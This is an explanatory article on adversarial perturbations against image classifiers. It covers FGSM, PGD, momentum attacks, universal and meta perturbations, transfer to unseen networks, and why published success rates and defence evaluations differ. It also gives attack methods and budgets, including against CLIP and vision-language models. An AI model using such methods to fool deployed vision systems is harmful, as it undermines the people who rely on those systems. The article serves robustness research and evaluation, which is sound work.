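# Meta and universal adversarial perturbations: how one perturbation can fool many images and many networks

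## Adversarial perturbations and the ways they can be shared

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", and are now nearly always neural networks. The change is often too faint for a person to see. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for each picture, but researchers have also found single perturbations that fool a classifier on most pictures, and perturbations that fool networks the attacker never examined.

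By 2004, people were getting spam past simpler classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a similar weakness in deep neural networks in December 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that a barely perceptible perturbation to an image could change a network's classification, and that the same altered image could fool a second network trained on different data. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs.

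### Loss, gradient and budget

The classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. After scaling, each number lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The classifier, a neural network, turns the list into a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the label with the highest probability.

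The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient gives, for each of the input's 3,072 numbers, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Changing the numbers slightly in the direction of the gradient makes the true label less probable.

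Without a limit on the change, an attacker could paste a truck over the cat, so a budget, written ε, caps the size of the perturbation. Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an ordinary 8-bit image change by up to 8 steps on its 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the picture barely changes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used both. On the same 0 to 255 scale, it allowed an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, each about 4% of the norm of a typical photograph (about 250 and 50,000 respectively).

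### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two labels. It multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results with a constant b:

s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + b

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image "cat" when its score is positive and "truck" when it is negative. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower a cat image's score the most by shifting every input by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which Goodfellow and colleagues write as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the average input lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all the inputs together lower it by about 0.96.

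A shift of 0.96 changes the label of some pictures but not others. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a score of 0.9 means "cat" with 71% probability. The shift lowers that score to −0.06, and the classifier labels the picture a truck. A picture that scores 3 drops to 2.04 and is still labelled a cat. The shift can grow with the number of inputs even if the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays the same. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if the weights kept the same average size (a generous assumption), a perturbation with the same ℓ∞ norm would shift the score by about 47.

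Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, the changes mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and if every weight is 0.01 in absolute value, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attacker's. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

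Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits stayed legible because they are almost pure black and white. The perturbation depends only on the model's weights and the picture's true label, so an attacker can reuse one perturbation for every 3 and its negative for every 7. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it changes from picture to picture. Whether one perturbation can still work on many pictures therefore has to be tested by experiment.

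### One perturbation for many images

A classifier f gives picture x the label f(x). An attacker computes an image-specific perturbation δ for a single picture x, and it succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Each new picture requires a new computation, which takes one gradient step in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or many small steps in iterative attacks.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed v that fools a network when added to many different pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require that v stay within the budget and that f(x + v) differ from f(x) for at least a chosen share of the pictures in some population, such as natural photographs. Finding v takes a fair amount of computation on the network, but the attacker can then add it to every new picture without running the network again.

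Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed a method between universal perturbations and those computed separately for each picture. A meta adversarial perturbation is also a single v shared by all pictures, but it serves as a starting point. The attacker adds v to a picture x, computes the gradient there, and takes one further step, which turns v into a perturbation v′ specific to that picture. The meta perturbation is good if f(x + v′) differs from f(x) for most pictures.

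### One perturbation for many networks

The other question is whether a perturbation works on networks besides the one that produced it. Attacks differ in how much the attacker can see of the victim model, the one under attack. In a white-box attack the attacker can read the victim's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack they cannot. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what they use: the victim's output scores, its output labels, or nothing from the victim. In the last kind, the transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect, then submits the perturbed image to the victim. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, consider this the more practical black-box approach because it avoids sending the victim many costly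 and suspicious queries.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. Because the targeted criterion is stricter, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack it refers to.

Sharing across images and sharing across networks are separate properties, and a perturbation can have either without the other. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves with no images in common and trained a network on each. Image-specific perturbations made for the first network, at their minimum size, gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with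 2.7% for noise of that strength. These perturbations transferred to another network even though each was made for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal", across images and "to some extent" across networks. The qualification matters because a universal perturbation can be much less effective on a network it was not made for.

Both kinds of sharing vary in degree. Huang and colleagues, who attack CLIP models (networks that learn to match pictures with text), distinguish four cases: a perturbation may transfer to new pictures from the same dataset, to pictures from other datasets, to other models, or to other tasks such as captioning. They also count an attack as white-box if the victim is one of several surrogates the attacker combines.

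Yuan and colleagues computed meta perturbations on one surrogate network, used them as starting points for attacks on six others, and described the outcome as transferability. But they took the one further step using the gradients of the network under attack, which requires white-box access to it. The experiment measures how well a starting point computed on one network works on another, which is an interesting property, but it leaves open what an attacker could do to a model whose gradients are hidden. A test of transfer would take the extra step on the surrogate and then give the resulting image to the target network.

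### Why success rates from different studies do not line up

Studies of the same kind of attack measure success differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. Yuan and colleagues report the accuracy that remains under attack. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate, which counts any prediction that differs from the true label as a success. Huang and colleagues use the same name for the relative loss of performance (clean score minus attacked score, divided by clean score). Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only pictures that the victim model classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway are not counted as successes.

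One result shows how much these measures can differ. Yuan and colleagues attacked ResNet50, a widely used network, on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 17.4%. The error rate under attack is therefore 82.6%, and the relative loss is 78.0 divided by 95.4, or 81.8%. The two accuracies do not determine the fooling rate. At least 7,800 pictures must have changed label, because the number of correct answers fell by that many. The rest depends on the 460 pictures that the network got wrong before the attack. If they all kept their wrong labels, the fooling rate is 78.0%. If the attack moved all 460 to the right label, then another 460 must have gone from right to wrong to leave the total at 1,740 correct, and the fooling rate is 87.2%.

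| What is counted | Who counts this way | ResNet50 result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Yuan and colleagues | 17.4% |
| Predictions that differ from the true label | Wang and colleagues | 82.6% |
| Relative loss of accuracy | Huang and colleagues | 81.8% |
| Correct predictions that turn wrong | Mamede and colleagues | 81.8% to 86.6% |
| Labels that change | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 78.0% to 87.2% |

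The spread is modest here because ResNet50 starts out nearly perfect. It widens when the victim makes many mistakes on clean pictures.

Research on transfer uses "fooling rate" in more than one sense. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it twice, neither time as the share of labels that change. In the survey's list of terms, it is the share of pictures that the victim misclassifies. In the section on evaluation, it is the share of the pictures fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls this conditional rate the "transfer rate" and has a separate version for targeted attacks. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 perturbed pictures fool the surrogate and 200 of those also fool the victim. The conditional rate is 50%, but the share of all pictures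 that fool the victim may be as low as 20%. The two rates converge only when the attack fools the surrogate nearly every time.

How a study combines the results from its surrogates can matter more than any of this. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, which label pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated, and attacked each one with perturbations from the others. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack method and 19.52% for another. They then pooled the two methods and excluded surrogates that shared the victim's architecture or were trained on all of its manipulated training pictures. When they counted a picture as a success if a perturbation from any remaining surrogate fooled the victim, the rate was 64.48%. This rate is relevant to an attacker who can submit many versions of a picture and needs only one to get through. An attacker with a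 single attempt has to guess which surrogate to use, so their chances are closer to the averages.

The budgets also differ. Yuan and colleagues and Mamede and colleagues allow a change of up to 8/255 per colour value, Huang and colleagues 12/255, and Wang and colleagues 16/255. In the linear example, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 doubles the shift in the score, from 0.96 to 1.93, without any improvement to the attack method.

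## White-box experiments: why many small steps beat one large step

A white-box attacker can fool a network by computing the gradient once, but recomputing it after each step usually works much better. On ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues found that FGSM, which takes one step, succeeded on 49.2% of images, while I-FGSM, which spreads the same budget over ten steps, succeeded on 99.6%.

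### One step along a straight line

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

where g_i is the gradient's entry for input i. As with the linear classifier, the sum is largest when every input moves by the full ε, each in the direction given by the sign of its g_i. That gives the formula for FGSM:

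x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient at picture x, and the sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. For logistic regression, the formula gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget, but for a deep network this is guaranteed only if the signs of the gradient stay the same all the way from x to x′.

The gradient often changes along the path of a large step. Many networks are built from piecewise linear units, so the space of possible pictures divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced straight lines through these regions and found that the FGSM direction crosses more borders than a random direction does. The paper argues that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. That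 seems too strong, since the gradient can change only slightly at a border, and FGSM does fool networks on many pictures. Still, the result means that a one-step attacker relies on a gradient that may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, say that FGSM "underfits" the network when the budget is large.

### Many steps, each with a new gradient

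An iterative attack applies the same rule repeatedly with a smaller step size α:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step takes any colour value more than ε from its original value, projection moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Attackers also keep every value between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image.

An example with two inputs shows what the new gradients contribute. Let a and b start at 0, let each move by at most 1 in either direction, and let the loss be

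L(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab

The gradient is (2 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At (0, 0) it equals (2, 1), so a small increase in either input raises the loss, and the straight-line approximation gives a loss of 3 if both rise by 1. FGSM raises both by 1 and reaches (1, 1), where L = 0, the same as at the start. The term −3ab has no slope at (0, 0), so it doesn't affect the first gradient, but at (1, 1) it cancels the entire gain. A shorter step in the same direction helps only a little, because the loss at (t, t) is 3t − 3t², which is never more than 0.75.

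Steps of 0.25, with a new gradient each time, follow a different path:

| Steps taken | (a, b) | Gradient there | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.25) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.25, −1.25) | 1.19 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | 2 |
| 5 | (1, −0.25) | (2.75, −2) | 2.5 |
| 6 | (1, −0.5) | (3.5, −2) | 3 |
| 7 | (1, −0.75) | (4.25, −2) | 3.5 |
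| 8 | (1, −1) | (5, −2) | 4 |

At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient's entry for b has turned negative, because a is now so large that raising b lowers L through the product term by more than it raises L directly. The third step therefore lowers b. After four steps the attack is at (1, 0), where L = 2. Each input has moved four times by 0.25, the same total distance as in FGSM's single step, so the gain over FGSM comes entirely from updating the direction. Projection then holds a at 1 while b keeps falling, and the eighth step reaches (1, −1), where L = 4. This is the maximum, because L is a straight line in each input separately, so its highest value must lie at a corner of the square, and the other three corners give 0, 2 and −6.

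*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measured how quickly the gradient turns in a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothes. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Durgule trained one version of the network to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1 and another to withstand up to 0.2, then attacked both with a budget of 0.1, using a quarter of it at each step. At the first step, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. So in the network trained at 0.2, the original gradient was a poor guide after only a quarter of the budget. Other architectures may give quite different values.

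### Step size, random starts and momentum

I-FGSM starts from the unaltered picture and usually sets α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out, the steps then cannot add up to more than ε, so no clipping is needed to stay within that limit. But an input that first moves the wrong way cannot reach the opposite limit. In the example, ten steps of 0.1 end at (1, −0.2), where L = 2.4. Even with an unlimited number of ever smaller steps, b would get no lower than −1/3, and the loss no higher than about 2.67.

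Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows larger steps and relies on the projection. It is called "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it a standard tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale with a budget of 8, so a colour value could change by up to 14 in total, which left room to reverse direction. They started from a random point within the budget instead of the original picture.

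Random starts help because the loss can have more than one peak. The two-variable example has a second peak at (−1, 1), where L = 2. The gradient there is (−1, 4), which pushes both inputs against their limits, so an attack that reaches this point stays there. With very small steps, about 35% of starts chosen uniformly at random end at this lower peak, and the rest end at the higher peak at (1, −1). An attacker who tries five random starts and keeps the best result misses the higher peak about one time in 200.

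A step can also be too long. With a step size of 1, the example attack goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, −2), and the next step takes it back to (0, 0). It alternates between these two points forever, with L = 0 at both. PGD with a fixed step size chooses each step from the current point alone, so once it returns to a point, it repeats the same cycle. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports such cycles in real networks, often between two points on the edge of the budget.

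Momentum is one way out. Dong and colleagues keep a running sum of past gradients and step in the direction of the sum:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

The first gradient sum, g_0, is zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which keeps steps with large gradients from dominating. The factor μ sets how much of the previous gradient sum to keep, and μ = 0 gives I-FGSM again. With μ = 1, the overlong step size of 1, and projection, the example attack still begins by jumping to (1, 1). There, the old normalized gradient (2/3, 1/3) and the new one (−1/3, −2/3) add up to (1/3, −1/3), so the second step leads to (1, 0) and the third to the maximum at (1, −1).

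In Dong and colleagues' white-box tests on four networks trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FGSM succeeded on 55.3% to 72.9% of images and I-FGSM on 98.6% to 100%. Adding momentum could barely improve on I-FGSM, and the success rate was 98.5% to 100%. Momentum helps on networks that the attacker cannot inspect, where plain iterative attacks do poorly.

### The price of extra steps

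Each step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The steps must run one after another, so the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, as Yuan and colleagues note.

The usual recommendation for evaluating a defence is to run at least 1,000 steps per picture. When Doldo and colleagues followed it on ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet network trained to resist attack, PGD took 29.1 million steps over the whole test set. When they stopped each run as soon as it entered a cycle, PGD took 2.7 million steps, and the network's accuracy under attack was still 58.15%. Almost all of the steps went to pictures that PGD never made the network misclassify. On the pictures where PGD succeeded, it took a median of three steps.

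The median was also three on an undefended ResNet50 for ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. An attacker who checks after every step and stops at the first error therefore needs far fewer steps than the usual limits allow. Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in three popular software libraries lack this check and always run to the step limit.

### Many peaks of similar height

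The two peaks in the small example have very different heights, 4 and 2. If peak heights varied that much in real networks, the outcome of an attack would depend heavily on luck, because a loss with thousands of inputs can have an enormous number of peaks.

Mądry and colleagues investigated this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and running it each time until the loss stopped rising. For each picture, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This was true for both ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, which are taught to classify attacked versions of their training pictures correctly. The final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

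The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, though it stayed well above its value at a random point. So each picture had many separate local maxima of nearly equal height. An attacker does not need to find the highest, because almost any of them works about as well. This would explain why such a simple method works on a function with so many local maxima.

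Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Even 100,000 starts cover a space with 784 or 3,072 dimensions only sparsely. If only one start in a million led to a particular peak, the experiment had about a 10% chance of finding it.

Attacks that reach similar losses can also produce different labels, since a small difference decides the label when a picture is near the border between two classes. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, FGSM reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 95.6%, and 40 steps of PGD reduced it to 93.2%. Running those 40 steps from each of 20 random starts per picture reduced it to 90.4%, and running 100 steps from each start reduced it to 89.3%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast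 Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also recommends random restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness. The benefit looks smaller on newer networks. When Doldo and colleagues tested seven defended CIFAR networks, jumping to a new random point whenever PGD entered a cycle lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

### When more steps do not help

These attacks depend on the gradient carrying useful information. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference and found that seven seemed strong because attackers could not use their gradients. Some defences put a non-differentiable operation in front of the classifier, such as a filter that rounds or cleans the picture, so the gradient did not exist or was wrong. Others changed the picture at random each time,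 which made any single gradient unreliable. A third group chained together so many computations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large.

The perturbations still existed, and the three researchers found them by computing a usable gradient. For a cleaning filter whose output closely resembles its input, they ran the filter as usual when computing the loss but left it out when computing the gradient. For defences that made random changes, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

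Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for this reason: a one-step attack outperforms an iterative one, a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, random guessing finds errors where a gradient-based attack finds none, or the success rate stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. An attacker with an unlimited budget could turn every picture into the same grey square, so if the network still seems robust, the attack is at fault.

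An ordinary network can cause the same problem by being too confident. If z_i is the network's score for label i, p_i the resulting probability and y the true label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + (the sum of p_i · ∇z_i over all wrong labels i)

When p_y is almost 1, every term is almost zero. Small values alone would do no harm, because the sign function ignores size. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and once the terms round to exactly zero there is no sign left to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a defended CIFAR-10 network where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing all the scores by a constant leaves every predicted label unchanged, yet it restored the gradient and made the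 attack effective. Their alternative loss does not depend on the scale of the scores at all:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score)

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) met the problem in undefended classifiers, which they had trained to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. PGD, its momentum variant and the newer Auto-PGD all failed against three convolutional networks because the software was returning gradients of zero. The networks seemed partly robust even to unlimited changes. Croce and Hein's loss needs at least three labels, but a bubble is either blank or marked, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted the loss to two labels, and the attacks began to work. They knew of no earlier case of this problem without a defence.

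Poor step sizes are a separate problem. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack was strong. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended networks. On average, though, accuracy under attack was only slightly lower with Auto-PGD (54.00%) than with the PGD variant that most often did best (54.84%).

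Doldo and colleagues found the opposite on five of seven CIFAR networks, where plain PGD left accuracy up to 11.5 points lower than Auto-PGD did. They argue that the original comparison handicapped PGD by giving it only 100 steps from each start. Gaps this large are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's averages, and may come more from settings or software than from the rule for choosing steps. To be safe, an evaluator can run both attacks and count the network as fooled on a picture if either succeeds.

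Croce and Hein's AutoAttack follows this principle. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of different kinds, one of which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. All but two had lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the accuracy was more than 10 points lower. AutoAttack is still commonly used as a benchmark. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it in detail and relies on RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under attack. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established method of adversarial training, can produce misleading gradients under some training settings.

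### Can a better start save steps?

A random start contains no information about the picture or the network, so the first steps of every attack go into finding a useful direction. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tried to learn those first steps in advance. They attacked vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, to try to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. Existing methods usually take hundreds of steps per pair of pictures. The researchers trained a small network, SPARK, on 50,400 pairs to produce a perturbation in four passes, and used its output as the starting point.

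With the attack method PRAFAttack, 50 steps from SPARK's starting point succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random one. The study measured success by comparing the victim model's captions. SPARK's perturbations succeeded 54.9% of the time with no further steps. Starting from them therefore removed the need for at least five-sixths of the steps, although SPARK first had to be trained. The victim models were different from the surrogates, so these success rates depend on both how well the attack increases the loss and how well the perturbations transfer.

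SPARK computes a new starting point for every pair of pictures, whereas the meta perturbation is the same for all pictures. Yuan and colleagues therefore face the harder question of whether one fixed starting point can replace most of the steps on every new picture.

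## Experiments that construct universal perturbations

A universal perturbation has to work without any further gradient step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write their two conditions on such a perturbation v as:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the maximum size of v in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, x is a random natural image, and δ is the share of images whose label v may fail to change. (Elsewhere δ often stands for the perturbation.) With δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

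### One picture at a time

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of pictures in turn. If adding the current v to a picture x already changes its label, the algorithm skips that picture. Otherwise it computes the smallest change to v, in the ℓ2 norm, that takes x + v across the decision boundary, the surface where the network's label changes. It adds this change to v and projects the sum back into the budget. After each full pass it measures the fooling rate on the whole set and stops once the rate reaches the target.

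The smallest push is hard to find exactly for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it with DeepFool, an earlier method that treats the boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes.

A small example shows how the updates interact. Suppose pictures have only two inputs, so that v = (v_1, v_2), and the ℓ∞ budget is 1. Near each of three pictures the boundary is a straight line:

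- Picture A changes label when 4v_1 + 3v_2 is at least 5.
- Picture B changes label when v_2 is at least 0.9.
- Picture C changes label when v_1 − v_2 is at least 0.5.

The smallest push always runs at right angles to the boundary. For A, starting from zero, it is (0.8, 0.6), which gives 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. The first pass goes as follows:

| Picture | v before | Smallest push | v after projection |
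|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| C | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.3, −0.3) | (1, 0.6) |

At the end of the pass, v fools only A. The push for C undid the one for B, and projection cut v_1 from 1.1 to 1, which left C just short of its boundary. On the second pass the algorithm skips A, raises v_2 to 0.9 for B, and lowers it to 0.7 for C. Every later pass does the same, so the fooling rate is one in three whenever the algorithm checks it. But after the update for B in each of these passes, v is (1, 0.9), which fools both A and B. This is the best possible result, because no v within the budget fools B and C together. If the algorithm visits the pictures in the order C, A, B, its first pass ends at that vector.

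Real networks have far more inputs and so more room for compromise, but each update is still based on only one picture. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the passes are not guaranteed to converge.

### Results on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got high fooling rates against six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They built each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others.

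| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ norm up to 10 | Fooling rate, ℓ2 norm up to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on new pictures as on the 10,000 used to construct them, with fooling rates within 2.4 percentage points of each other. They also worked on the other five networks, though less well. Retraining a network on perturbed pictures helped only a little.

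The lower ℓ∞ fooling rates are due more to the algorithm than to the networks, since later methods fool VGG-16 on more than 98% of images with the same ℓ∞ limit.

To test whether any change of this size would confuse a network, the researchers compared several perturbations on CaffeNet, each with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of pictures, and a random vector fooled it on 10%. They estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical picture. A perturbation computed for one randomly chosen picture also did much worse than the universal one, as did the sum of the perturbations for many pictures. The algorithm's repeated corrections therefore matter, even though it builds the universal perturbation entirely from image-specific ones.

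Even when built from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, the perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen pictures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) got lower rates when they ran the same algorithm on GoogLeNet for *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. Their rate was 15.91% with 500 pictures and 55.01% with 10,000, compared with 78.9% for 10,000 in the original experiment. Different copies of the network or a different number of passes could explain the gap.

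### Many perturbations, few wrong labels

A network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed five different ones for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the images used to build them. The five look alike, but the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, so they point in nearly perpendicular directions. A defense that blocks one may therefore not block the others.

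The wrong answers are much less varied. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from one label to another whenever most pictures of the first class received the second label after the attack. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label, which nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers guess that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of pictures, so moving a picture in a fixed direction often lands it in one of those regions.

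Later work suggests that a universal perturbation may work like a second, very faint picture whose features outweigh those of the photograph, which would explain why so many different photographs end up with the same label. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, gave DenseNet-121 one of its own universal perturbations as if it were a picture. The network classified the whole pattern as a safe, and enlarged pieces of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a related finding, that photographs behave like noise relative to the perturbation.

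### Averaging over many pictures

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the picture-by-picture corrections with ordinary gradient steps. Their objective is the average loss over N pictures:

maximise (1/N) · (the sum of L(x_i + v) over all pictures), with ‖v‖_p ≤ ε

The update is the PGD rule, except that the gradient is an average over a batch B of pictures and the step changes the shared v:

v ← Π(v + α · sign(average of ∇L(x_i + v) over B))

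In the three-picture example, suppose each picture's loss rises at the same rate as the left-hand side of its condition. The gradients are then (4, 3), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Their sum is (5, 3), so one sign step of size 1 moves v to (1, 1), which fools A and B. The order of the pictures no longer matters, because all three contribute to the same step.

Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the attack could raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong about a few pictures rather than by fooling many. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each picture's loss at a value β. With β = 9, a picture's loss stops growing once the probability of its true label falls below about 0.0001. On the Inception-V3 network, the attack did better with this cap than without one.

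They compared the two approaches on the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten passes each and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. On GoogLeNet, the older algorithm reduced accuracy on unseen pictures from 69.7% to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds. The batch method reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, the batch method was about six times as fast and again reduced accuracy more. They reported accuracy because the fooling rate also rises when a perturbation corrects a misclassification.

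The form of the step matters too. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, perturbations built with plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.56%, while those built with sign steps reduced it to 13.79%. Steps with momentum did about as well as sign steps.

Batch optimisation also makes targeted attacks easy to formulate. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) keeps the same procedure but minimises the average loss for one chosen label instead of maximising the loss for the original labels.

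Most later methods that use images refine this recipe. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* that small batches led to vanishing gradients and large ones led to poor local maxima. Their method, SGA, takes several trial steps on small batches, adds up the gradients, and then uses the total to take one real step.

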